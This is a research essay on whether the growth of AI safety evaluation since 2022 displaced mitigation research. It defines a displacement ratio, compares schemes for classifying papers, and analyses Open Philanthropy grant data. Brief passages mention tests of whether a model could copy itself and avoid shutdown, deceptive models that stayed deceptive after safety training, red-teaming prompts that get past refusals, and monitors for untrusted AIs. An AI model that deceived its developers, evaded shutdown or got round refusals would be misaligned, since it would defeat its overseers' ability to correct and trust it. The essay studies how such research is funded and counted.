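# Did AI safety evaluation displace mitigation research? The evidence that could settle it

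## What displacement means and who says it happened

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether people misuse a system or it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Much of their technical work is either evaluation or mitigation research. Evaluation measures what AI systems can do, how they tend to behave and how much risk they carry. Mitigation research develops ways to make the systems safer, such as new training methods or safeguards that block dangerous requests. Evaluation has grown quickly since about 2022, and some people in the field think it grew at the expense of mitigation research. Others think evaluation brought in money and people that AI safety would not otherwise have had, or that its results gave companies a reason to do more mitigation.

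Suppose that a new AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator writes questions and laboratory problems, gives them to the model and reports how much useful help it provides. A mitigation researcher works on a way to train the model to refuse. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Marius Hobbhahn wrote in *A starter guide for Evals* that evaluations do not make a model safer on their own, just as testing does not end a pandemic, but that good decisions depend on them. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, one of the main evaluation organisations. Some work, such as testing how well a safeguard holds up, is partly evaluation and partly mitigation.

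### How evaluation grew

The growth began in 2022 with ARC Evals, a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in California. One of its early projects tested whether a language model could copy itself to a new server, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. An early post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, praised the team's evaluations but classed them as governance work that buys time rather than as research into making AI safe. In 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit called METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

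Apollo Research opened in London in May of that year. Apollo Research (2023) split its first agenda between evaluation and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The agenda concentrated on deception, where a model appears to share its makers' aims but does not. In November the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Shortly before the summit, *Can we make AI safe?*, a profile of Hobbhahn in Prospect magazine, still described AI safety as the work of a small number of researchers. Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute centred on testing new models: the UK AI Safety Institute (the AI Security Institute since 2025) and the US AI Safety Institute (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2025).

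Companies hired evaluators too. The nonprofit METR claimed credit in a job advert, *Technical Recruiter*, for inspiring several leading AI companies to build their own evaluation teams. METR had about 20 staff at the time. By November 2026 it listed 25 technical staff, plus operations, policy and leadership teams. According to Zach Stein-Perlman's summary, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff also worked inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, with a high level of access to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research.

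### The claim and its rivals

In 2024 Thomas Barnes analyzed the grants database of Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety, in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. By Barnes's count, evaluation received about two thirds of that year's technical safety grants, while funding for everything else had fallen steeply since 2022. Barnes worried that the field would end up with "a great understanding of how / when scary AI systems emerge" and little else. That understanding would not stop anyone from building such systems and might not lead anyone to act once they existed.

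Barnes reported the two trends but did not say that one caused the other. The stronger claim, displacement, is that some mitigation research would have happened if evaluation had not grown.

Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy replied that evaluation results can make companies more willing to add safeguards. A company may not spend much on a hazard that its managers regard as speculative. The hazard is harder to dismiss once a test shows that the company's own model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. If this happens often enough, evaluation increases mitigation rather than displacing it.

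Barnes and Nadeau disagree about whether people with power over a model act on what a test finds. Anton Leicht gave a reason for pessimism in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, which is that companies were releasing models alongside fairly alarming test results that had no tangible effect on the releases. Leicht argued that each time this happens, everyone gets a little more used to doing nothing, and the next result carries less weight. Leicht nonetheless regards evaluation as a cornerstone of safety policy. The argument dates from the period of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, when no jurisdiction required a model to pass particular tests before release.

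The original case for responsible scaling policies supports Nadeau's side. Under such a policy, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place before its models reach certain capabilities. Holden Karnofsky (2026) recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had worked with METR on the idea in 2023, and that the first goal was to make developers "move with urgency and focus on risk mitigations". A company that has declared a capability unsafe without a given safeguard has a strong motive to get the safeguard ready, and evaluation tells it when the deadline is near. Karnofsky's account is good evidence of what the designers hoped for, but it doesn't establish whether the policies worked that way, and he was writing to explain why Anthropic was changing its own policy.

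Nadeau's argument also has a gap, at least as an answer to the displacement claim. A company can respond to a bad result by switching on an existing filter, which makes the model safer but adds nothing to mitigation *research*. Demand for safeguards becomes demand for research only where existing methods fall short, or where the company expects them to soon.

A third view is that evaluators mostly came from outside AI safety, so mitigation research lost few people to evaluation. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, took this position in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. She estimated that only two or three of METR's employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining, and said that she tries not to pull people away from other good work. Another participant disagreed, having recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around AI safety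 for years. The dispute is partly over what counts as having been in the field. Hobbhahn gives the outsider view some support in his guide, where he writes that evaluation takes less background knowledge than many other fields and that newcomers can contribute early. Apollo Research also spent part of its first year trying to grow evaluation and make it more accessible. But easy entry could also divert people from mitigation research before they join the field, since a graduate who would have spent a year learning to do it can start on evaluations next month instead.

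The complaint that evaluation displaced mitigation research often gets mixed up with the complaint that it crowds out work on regulation. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes the second complaint. Apollo's account of how its audits would reduce risk assumes regulations that require independent audits and require action when the results are bad. The essay objects that no such regulations exist, and that people who could be campaigning for them are running tests. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a related charge in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion. He estimated that roughly 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had gone to plans that rely on evaluations and conditional promises by companies, and thought it would have been better to press governments to slow AI down. Someone replied that this overstated the shift, because many people had kept developing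 techniques against misbehaving AI. Evaluation could have drawn people away from regulation without drawing any from mitigation research, or the reverse, so evidence for one complaint should not count as evidence for the other.

### The displacement ratio

Displacement comes in degrees, and a ratio expresses them:

displacement ratio = (M₀ − M₁) / (E₁ − E₀)

M is the amount of mitigation research and E is the amount of evaluation. The subscript 1 marks the actual world, and 0 marks the counterfactual world in which evaluation did not grow. The numerator is therefore the mitigation research lost because evaluation grew, and the denominator is the evaluation added. A ratio of 1 means full displacement, with one unit of mitigation lost for every unit of evaluation gained. A ratio of 0 means no displacement, and a negative ratio means that the growth in evaluation increased mitigation.

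Suppose the number of evaluators rises from 10 to 100 and mitigation research has 300 staff at the end of the period. Without the boom, there would still have been 10 evaluators, and mitigation research would have had 345 staff. The ratio is (345 − 300) / (100 − 10), or 45/90, which is 0.5. This means the field has one fewer mitigation researcher for every two evaluators the boom added.

The formula does not include the number of mitigation researchers at the start of the period. If there were 200, mitigation research grew by half during the evaluation boom, but the displacement was the same. Whether mitigation research grew or shrank therefore doesn't show whether it was displaced.

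Much of the public argument, including Barnes's two thirds, runs on shares. A share is a field's percentage of the total, as against its level, the absolute amount. In the example the two move in opposite directions: mitigation's level rises from 200 to 300, while its share of the combined staff falls from 95 percent (200 of 210) to 75 percent (300 of 400). Shares turn out to be a poor guide to displacement. Without the boom, mitigation would have made up 97 percent of the total, or 345 of 355. With 100 evaluators in place, the possible outcomes look like this:

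| Displacement ratio | Mitigation staff | Mitigation's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 75% |
| 0 | 345 | 78% |
| −0.5 | 390 | 80% |

Mitigation's share drops by at least 17 percentage points in every row, including the row where evaluation helped mitigation. Nearly all of the drop occurs because evaluation grows from a tiny base, which lowers mitigation's percentage of the total even when mitigation research does not decline.

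Levels are more informative, but only alongside a good estimate of M₀, which nobody can observe directly. The ratio is very sensitive to M₀. In the example, it would be 0 if the field had been heading for 300 mitigation researchers anyway, and 1 if it had been heading for 390. A forecasting error of 13 percent is enough to change the result from half displacement to none or to full displacement, depending on the direction of the error. Few people would trust themselves to forecast the size of a young research field that closely.

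### Confounders and natural experiments

The obvious way to estimate M₀ is to extend the earlier trend in mitigation research. We can then check whether the actual numbers fall short of it. This comparison can be misleading if a confounder is present, meaning something else that changed at the same time and could produce the same shortfall.

*The Field of AI Alignment* tells a story about two invented researchers that suggests how people could move from mitigation to evaluation without being displaced. Alice spends months on a hard problem, how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, then realises she is getting nowhere and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on something more tractable, gets results and stays. If there were many researchers like Alice and some went into evaluation, career records would show people leaving mitigation research to become evaluators, just as they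 would if evaluation had displaced mitigation. But these researchers would have left because the problem was so hard, and they would have gone into something else if no evaluation organisation had existed.

One way around this is a natural experiment, a change made for unrelated reasons that affects some people or organisations and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. Suppose a government cuts spending across all its departments and closes an evaluation team of 40. Within a year, 20 of the 40 are doing mitigation research, compared with 2 of 40 from a similar team that kept its budget. The closure then accounts for about 18 moves, which suggests a ratio near 18/40, or 0.45. Because the cut had nothing to do with the state of mitigation research, the Alice problem affects both teams alike, and comparing them mostly removes it.

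Even a clean case shows only what happens when evaluation shrinks, while the dispute is about what happened when it grew. Someone who would have gone into mitigation research in 2022 if evaluation had not attracted her may no longer be employable there after three years of building tests. The experiment would then understate the original displacement. The 2025 restructuring of the British and American institutes comes closest to a real example of such an experiment.

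### What evaluation could have taken

Evaluation and mitigation research can compete for several scarce resources, and the answer need not be the same for each.

Critics mention money most often. If a funder sets aside a fixed sum for AI safety, every grant for evaluation leaves less for other work. A commenter on the post *What's the deal with evals* speculated that funders might favor evaluations because they yield a concrete product, whereas theoretical research may produce nothing tangible, and because AI companies like evaluations and will use them. Grants from donors new to AI safety would not draw on that fixed sum. METR names among its supporters the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, along with the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. It also names Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which support AI safety more broadly and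 could have put the same money into mitigation research. The list does not show which kind of donor gave more.

People are harder to replace than money, at least in the short run. An experienced researcher who spends the year on evaluations does not spend it on safeguards, however generous the funding. Evaluation can therefore fully displace people from mitigation research without displacing any money. For example, a donor new to the field might fund an evaluation team that hires from mitigation groups. Those groups would keep their grants but be unable to fill the vacant posts.

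Inside companies, the tightest limits may be on computing power and managers' attention. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a reference allocation of 50 percent of computing power for research on more capable models, 45 percent for serving customers and 5 percent for safety research. It asks whether additional computing power for safety should come from the customer share or the capability research share. Whether evaluation displaces mitigation research also depends on which share it uses. Tests run on the 5 percent reduce the computing time left for mitigation research by the same amount, while tests run on the other 95 percent don't reduce it. METR runs its evaluations partly on free model access from AI companies, and outsiders can't easily tell which share of a company's computing power that access uses.

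Attention is even harder to count. A safety lead with a release date three weeks away may spend all three weeks on the tests the release requires. But Karnofsky's capability thresholds were meant to steer attention towards mitigation, so the ratio for attention could be negative in a company where the ratio for computing power is positive.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If the hypotheses differ only in a number that nobody can observe, testing them requires other data on which their predictions differ. Grants, careers and papers each provide some data of this kind.

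| Hypothesis | Grants | Careers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full displacement (ratio near 1) | Evaluation grows and total safety funding is no larger than it would have been | Evaluators leave mitigation jobs that then stay empty, or turn such jobs down | Mitigation papers fall below trend by about as many as evaluation papers gain |
| Partial displacement (between 0 and 1) | Total funding grows, but by less than evaluation does | Some evaluators come from mitigation or were heading there; others were not | Mitigation papers fall below trend by less than evaluation papers gain |
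| No displacement (0) | Evaluation lives on new donors, or on budgets that mitigation could not have drawn on | Evaluators come from other fields and would not have gone into mitigation | Mitigation papers stay on trend |
| Negative displacement (below 0) | Mitigation funding rises above trend after worrying results | Employers add mitigation posts in response to test results; evaluators move into them | Mitigation papers rise above trend and take up problems that evaluators found |

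The predictions about grants follow from the definition. Total safety work grows by the gain in evaluation minus the loss in mitigation, so the ratio equals 1 − (growth in the total ÷ growth in evaluation). In the worked example, the total is 400 people instead of 355, a gain of 45. Evaluation gains 90, so the ratio is 1 − (45 ÷ 90), or 0.5.

Neighbouring rows of the table are hard to tell apart in practice. A curriculum vitae lists the jobs a person held but not the offers they declined, so careers may look closer to the "no displacement" row than they are. If a benchmark takes a third as long to produce as a new training method, equal numbers of papers represent very unequal amounts of work. Displacement through hiring happens at once, while demand for safeguards builds up only after tests have produced results and managers have absorbed them. The ratio could therefore be 0.5 in the first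 year and negative by the third.

### Why displacement would not prove a mistake

Suppose that someone did establish a ratio of 0.5. Whether the growth of evaluation was a mistake would still depend on what each kind of work is worth. Write v_E for the value of one additional evaluator, v_M for the value of one additional mitigation researcher and d for the displacement ratio. The net value of the growth is then

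(E₁ − E₀) × (v_E − d × v_M)

which is positive whenever v_E is greater than d times v_M. At a ratio of 0.5, an evaluator has to be worth only half as much as a mitigation researcher for the field to come out ahead. At full displacement, evaluation has to be the better use of a person outright. (The formula leaves out whatever the newcomers would have done outside AI safety.)

People disagree about both v_E and v_M. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports a high v_E. It says that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability, and that better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical within months. *What just happened?* casts doubt on a high v_M, arguing that no widely shared definition of "alignment research" remains under which such research is robustly good for the world. In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob likewise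 gets tangible results that bring him no closer to solving any problem that matters. If much of the missing mitigation research would have been like Bob's, its absence did little harm.

The strongest argument on the other side is that even a temporary displacement does lasting harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models safety research as building a stock of knowledge that reduces every later hazard, so knowledge that arrives early protects more of what follows. In that model, a temporary displacement leaves the field less protected during the intervening years than it could have been.

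A ratio of zero would not show that evaluation was worthwhile either. If Leicht is right that everyone learns to ignore test results when earlier ones had no consequences, some evaluations have a negative v_E and did harm even if they took nothing from mitigation research.

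## Which work counts as evaluation and which as mitigation

The predictions about grants, careers and papers all compare the amount of evaluation with the amount of mitigation research, so someone has to classify the work before testing any of them. The totals depend heavily on how the two categories are defined. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort nearly 70,000 conference papers and found about 2,200 on AI safety. If only the three subfields with "evaluation" in their names count as evaluation, the total is 115 papers. Adding red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, brings it to 537.

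### Four borderline cases

A project counts as evaluation if its main product is a measurement, and as mitigation research if its main product is a method. Most projects are easy to classify by asking what another team could use on its own model, but some kinds of work are harder.

Red-teaming often ends with developers fixing the weaknesses it found. Suppose testers spend a month writing prompts that get past a model's refusals, and the developers then train the model to refuse those prompts. The model is safer, but if the developers used a standard recipe, the project counts as evaluation because its only new product is a list of weaknesses. It would count as mitigation research if they developed a better way to turn attacks into training data. Both projects include the same month of attacks, and a reader may not be able to tell them apart from the abstract alone.

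Interpretability can serve either purpose. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a review of papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes several uses for it. A developer could check a model for deception before deciding whether to release it, which is evaluation. Researchers have also changed a model's behaviour by turning specific internal features up or down, which is a step towards mitigation. But a lot of interpretability is basic science that might one day help with both, and it is better to count this work separately. Interpretability made up about a quarter of the papers in that review and over a third of Silva's safety papers, so forcing it into either category would distort the totals badly.

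Some researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave so that they can test remedies on it. They call it a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. In one such experiment, described by Delaney and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally stayed deceptive after safety training. The result is a measurement, so the experiment counts as evaluation under the definitions. But it also shows how well a remedy works, as a drug trial does, and most people would call a drug trial research on treatment. A project that tries six remedies and finds one that works has also produced a method. A sorting rule could reasonably count model organism work as either evaluation or mitigation, as long as it does so consistently.

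A monitor scores a model's output for danger and blocks anything above a threshold. Building a better monitor is mitigation research, even though the monitor has to measure danger before it can block anything, because the result is a method for preventing harm. If developers turn off the blocking and run the same monitor for a month to learn how often their model misbehaves, that work is evaluation.

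### How existing schemes sort the same work

Researchers have built several sorting schemes, mostly for other purposes, and the schemes treat these cases very differently. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the latest edition of a recurring survey, includes red-teaming in its top-level *Evals* section. It puts monitors that block attacks under *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* and interpretability aimed at problems such as finding hidden goals under *Pragmatic interpretability*. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorts about 3,500 papers on AI safety and AI ethics by the risks they address and the mitigation strategies they discuss. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* is one researcher's outline of the field.

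| Scheme | Red-teaming | Interpretability | Model organisms | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Robustness, if it leads to adversarial training | Own category | Own category | Control of untrusted AIs |
| Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety | Evals | Outside Evals | Closest match is red-teaming, in Evals | Outside Evals, as safeguards |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Mitigation strategy (robustness) | Mitigation strategy | No category | Mitigation strategy (monitoring, detection and evaluation) |
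| Silva | Robustness and defence | Own group | Threat modelling and evals | Monitoring goes with interpretability, safeguards with evals |
| *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* | Evaluation and deployment | Separate section | Evaluation and deployment | Evaluation and deployment |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scheme is the furthest from the two definitions, because it includes benchmarks and audits among mitigation strategies. That suits their purpose of comparing safety research with ethics research. But anyone who used the scheme to look for displacement would count every new benchmark as new mitigation, so mitigation would seem to grow whenever evaluation did. Silva's headings could also mislead. The group with "evals" in its name has 259 papers, but 124 of them are about safeguards, and red-teaming is in another group.

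The schemes also differ in how many labels a paper can have. Delaney and colleagues gave each paper the single label that fit best. In their discussion they cite a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues twice, once for testing whether models have dangerous capabilities and once for unlearning, a method of removing dangerous knowledge from a model. A single label would leave out one of those contributions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allowed up to three labels per paper, and the Shallow Review lets the same work appear in several places. Multiple labels can record both contributions, but a paper counted under both evaluation and mitigation makes both look bigger, and the totals then add up to more than the amount of work done.

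Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. Silva compared the results with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller. Of 1,882 matching papers that they had classified as safety, only 27 percent met Silva's narrower definition, and most of the rest were reliability work or general machine learning. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a definition it calls "broad by design", which includes testing, monitoring, explainability and bias. Its totals can show how fast safety research is growing but not how that research divides between evaluation and mitigation.

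Widening a survey's scope to include evaluations lowers mitigation's share of the listed work, even if nobody changes what they work on. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier edition of the Arb survey, was originally going to cover only alignment, but its scope was widened to safety after people pointed out that the narrower label would leave out evaluations.

### Papers, people, teams and organisations

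Classifying papers leaves out unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies don't publish much of their robustness research, because publishing a defence can help attackers get round it. If companies publish their test results more readily, a count of papers will miss more mitigation research than evaluation research.

Classifying work by who does it includes unpublished work, but the categories usually come from job titles. Someone with "evaluations" in her title who spends two days a week on safeguards counts as a full-time evaluator.

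Classifying whole teams raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, one safety team at Google DeepMind handles evaluations and threat models, and another handles mitigations such as training models to refuse, so both are easy to label. But the Loss of Control team works on both alignment evaluations and control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is untrustworthy. Either label would be wrong for part of its work. Labels for whole organisations are even less precise. For example, Apollo Research would count as pure evaluation even though its first agenda also covered interpretability.

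Sorting work by team or organisation could hide the displacement in dispute. If a team gradually stops developing safeguards and starts writing tests, a count at that level will show no change.

### Single labels and fractions

One remedy is to split each project's headcount between the two categories. A ten-person project that is 60 percent evaluation and 40 percent mitigation would then count as six evaluators and four mitigation researchers, rather than as ten evaluators under a single label.

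Single labels also exaggerate gradual change. Suppose 20 mixed teams of five people each shift from 45 percent evaluation to 55 percent. The number of people counted as working on evaluation rises from 45 to 55 if each team is split by its share of the work, but from 0 to 100 if each team is labeled by its larger share.

The fractions are hard to estimate. Coders can't get a figure like 60 percent from an abstract, and a team leader who supplies one may skew it towards whatever the funder likes. Silva used a coarser scale to rate how central safety or ethics was to a paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal of equal weight and 3 for the primary goal. Coders could use a similar scale, counting a project as 1 if it is mainly evaluation, 0.5 if it is evenly mixed and 0 if it is mainly mitigation. They probably couldn't make finer distinctions reliably.

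### How sorting errors create false trends

Suppose a field has 100 projects every year, of which 40 are really evaluation and 60 are mitigation. In 2022 the coders (the people who assign the labels) aren't used to thinking of evaluation as a field. They mislabel 25 percent of evaluation projects as mitigation and 5 percent of mitigation projects as evaluation. By 2025 the term "evaluation" is widely used, and they mislabel 5 percent of evaluation projects and 20 percent of mitigation projects.

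| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| True number of evaluation projects | 40 | 40 |
| Evaluation projects that coders get right | 30 | 38 |
| Mitigation projects that coders call evaluation | 3 | 12 |
| Evaluation count | 33 | 50 |
| Mitigation count | 67 | 50 |

Evaluation seems to have gained 17 projects and mitigation to have lost 17, although the actual mix of work didn't change. Anyone who used 2022 as the counterfactual would calculate a displacement ratio of exactly 1. When each project has one label and the total is fixed, a labeling error that adds a project to one category removes it from the other. A change in these errors over time therefore always looks like full displacement.

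Labeling errors distort the trend less when their rate stays the same from year to year. Suppose coders mislabel 10 percent of evaluation projects as mitigation, and 10 percent of mitigation projects as evaluation, every year. If evaluation projects really rose from 20 to 60 out of 100, the coded data would show a rise from 26 to 58. The measured increase would be too small, but still visible.

Researchers can correct the counts if they know the error rates. Write a for the share of evaluation projects that coders call mitigation, b for the share of mitigation projects that they call evaluation, and N for the total. Then

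true evaluation = (counted evaluation − b × N) / (1 − a − b)

For 2025 this gives (50 − 20) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 30/0.75 = 40, and the 2022 figures also give 40. But the formula needs separate error rates for each year, so experts would have to check a sample from every year by hand.

The existing data sets give some reason to expect drift. ETO trained its classifier on labels from simple rules, mostly based on keywords, and says rules could also use publication year. It accepted rules that correctly labeled as few as 74 percent of the papers they flagged. The classifier may be more accurate than the rules, but its error rate could easily differ from year to year.

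The 2024 edition of the Shallow Review divided the field into control and understanding, while the 2025 edition divides it into black-box and white-box work and gives evaluations their own section because there are so many. The team writes on the review's *Methodology* page that the categories are specific to that year, and that the list grew partly because "we looked harder". Comparing the two editions would therefore mix changes in the field with changes in how the review classifies work.

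A bigger sample doesn't correct errors that tend to go in the same direction. Silva ran a second language model on a sample of papers, and one of the study's authors settled the disagreements between the two models. The author found 18 mistakes in the first stage of sorting, all of them papers that the original model had kept but should have dropped.

### A protocol for sorting

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) has a good plan to copy, though it addresses the different question of how often alignment papers follow practices such as independent verification. The plan, which Navaie registered publicly in advance, calls for a random sample of at least 30 papers from four research areas, a fixed codebook (the written rules for assigning labels), two coders and a report on how well they agree. So far Navaie has published only a pilot with ten papers and one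 coder. None of the ten cited an independent check of its central claim, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that do extends up to 28 percent.

A study of displacement would need a much larger sample. If 15 of 30 papers are evaluation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from 33 to 67 percent. If 200 of 400 are, it runs from 45 to 55 percent. A study of trends needs 400 papers for each year.

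Before they start, the researchers should publish a codebook with a ruling on each borderline case and criteria for which work is eligible. Silva left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one would expect to find many evaluation papers. Coders should label work from all years together, in random order and with the dates hidden, so that any change in their habits affects every year alike.

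Two people should then label every project without consulting each other. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 60 of 100 projects evaluation and 40 mitigation, and they agree on 80. Coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

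Kappa falls when one label is much more common than the other. For 85 percent of papers, Silva's two models agreed on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers met this criterion, so the models would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance alone. Silva also reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79, an agreement statistic less affected by this imbalance.

The lower figure, kappa, can be more informative, though. Evaluation was rare in 2022. If two coders each label 10 of 100 projects as evaluation but never choose the same one, they still agree on the 80 projects that both call mitigation. Kappa is then −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76 even though the coders agree on no evaluation projects. It is safest to publish each year's full table of who gave which label alongside any summary statistic.

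The agreement figures should also come from the first pass, before coders revise their scores. In a separate part of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared a language model's scores with their own, and kappa was 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The final scores may well be better, but the higher kappas no longer measure agreement between independent judgements. One coder sorted their papers by mitigation strategy, with no independent check. Navaie reports a kappa of 0.79 from a separate audit of eight papers, but a second coder had scored only three of them.

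Perfect agreement between coders wouldn't settle whether red-teaming counts as evaluation or mitigation, because coders using the same codebook will make the same debatable choice. Researchers should therefore report every result under two definitions of evaluation. The narrow one would cover only tests and audits whose sole product is a measurement, and the broad one would add red-teaming, model organisms and interpretability for auditing. If mitigation research falls below its expected level under both definitions, the choice of definition can't explain the shortfall. If it falls below that level only under the broad one, the reason may just be that red-teaming was counted as evaluation instead of mitigation.

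## Open Philanthropy's grants from 2022 to 2025

The most cited evidence for displacement is Thomas Barnes's count of grants from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In October 2024 Barnes downloaded the funder's public grants database, kept the grants for reducing risks from advanced AI and removed those about policy. He sorted the rest by topic, usually based only on the grant's name.

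Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* put technical safety grants for 2024 at $28 million at the time of writing, with 68 percent going to evaluation and benchmarking. Grants for other technical safety work fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023. He projected $10.8 million for 2024, 83 percent less than in 2022.

"Everything else" covers much more than mitigation research, including interpretability, forecasting and field-building (recruiting and training people for AI safety). If the funder had cut student fellowships and kept every grant for safeguards, Barnes's series would still have fallen. He spent only a few hours on the exercise and warned that it contained errors.

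### How much of the fall evaluation can explain

Barnes's figures allow a rough upper limit on how much of the fall was due to evaluation. Evaluation received 68 percent of the $28 million, or $19 million, which left $9 million for other work. Barnes scaled that $9 million up to $10.8 million for the full year, and the same scaling brings evaluation to about $23 million. The upper limit assumes that every dollar of the $23 million would otherwise have gone to other technical safety grants.

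| Starting year | Fall in other grants by 2024 | Most that evaluation could account for | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $32.6 million | $23 million | 70% |
| 2022 | $51.3 million | $23 million | 45% |

Even if every dollar of evaluation funding displaced a dollar of other grants, something else accounts for about $10 million of the fall in other grants after 2023, or $28 million of the fall after 2022. The most that displacement could explain is probably lower than the table shows, because only growth in evaluation funding can displace other grants, and the table treats the whole $23 million as growth.

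This doesn't rule out a displacement ratio of 1. Other grants might have dropped to $34 million for unrelated reasons, and then to $11 million because the benchmarks used up the money. But an unrelated cause big enough to remove $28 million could have removed the other $23 million too, so the fall in Barnes's series is consistent with either explanation.

The limit also depends on the assumption that a dollar of evaluation displaces at most a dollar of other work, which is reasonable if money was scarce. But if the funder was short of staff, a small evaluation grant that took a lot of staff time to investigate could have displaced a much larger grant that nobody had time for.

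### Later totals from the funder

Nadeau also told Barnes that the year had two months left and that some approved grants had not reached the website. Barnes's projection allowed for the remaining months but not for the missing grants, which made a large difference. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* put technical safety research at about $50 million for 2024, including about $25 million for benchmarks. That leaves about $25 million for other work, more than twice Barnes's projection.

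The funder's later figures for 2024 are a little lower. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million, and Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, gives $40 million. If both include the benchmarks, other work received $21 million by the first figure or $15 million by the second.

The 2022 starting point is even less certain. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the technical safety grants at the time, estimated in *New roles on my team* (2023) that they came to only about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount by October 2023. Barnes's figure for 2022 is two and a half times as large, even excluding evaluation grants. His filter most likely included grants that she did not count as technical safety.

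By the funder's own figures, the total therefore rose from about $25 million in 2022 to between $40 million and $50 million in 2024. If the total would otherwise have stayed at $25 million, and the benchmarks account for $25 million of growth in evaluation, the displacement ratio is between 0 and 0.4. The same calculation with Barnes's figures, taking 2022 as the counterfactual, gives 2.2. Neither result is a reliable estimate, because much else changed at the funder in those two years. But the fall in Barnes's figures largely disappears in the funder's own totals, which weakens it as evidence of displacement.

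Another commenter pointed out that Barnes's filter left out a separate budget, from which Open Philanthropy pays for a lot of technical field-building. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a combined 2024 total of $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building. Benchmarks were about 15 percent of that total. Some of the field-building money trained future mitigation researchers, and some trained future evaluators.

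### The benchmark call

Barnes noted that most of the 2024 evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals. Open Philanthropy opened it in November 2023 and closed it on July 26, 2024, after awarding $25 million. It expected to give each project between $300,000 and $3 million over six months to two years. Applicants had to build a set of tasks for AI agents (systems that take actions such as running programs or using a web browser) and report how well at least one agent did on them.

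The rules excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests and tests of their values or alignment. These grants therefore count as evaluation even under the narrowest definition, and a mitigation researcher could get the money only by switching to evaluation.

The benchmark grants were concentrated in one year because the call for them had opening and closing dates. If the funder had spread them over three years, evaluation's share in 2024 would have been much smaller. A companion call for research on forecasting the effects of language models closed in May 2024 after awarding only $2 million, according to Coefficient Giving.

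### Other reasons for the fall

Daniel Dewey, Catherine Olsson and Nick Beckstead left the technical safety program in 2021. For a while nobody was in charge of it, and Holden Karnofsky handled the bigger grants while Asya Bergal handled the smaller ones. Cotra took over in late 2022 and spent her first months on emergency grants, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its charitable fund. During 2024 she decided to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outside expert to replace her, failed to find one, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro late that year.

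In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said that it had spent too slowly, mainly because it had trouble hiring senior people and was disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. Favaloro also blamed a shortage of grantmakers, and added that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

Nobody at Open Philanthropy blamed evaluation for the cuts. If disappointment with earlier grants was the main cause, the funder would have cut those grants even without its call for benchmark proposals, and displacement would be zero. Cotra said the funder gave considerably more in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, with fewer people working on the grants, so a staff shortage can't by itself explain why Barnes's series peaked in 2022.

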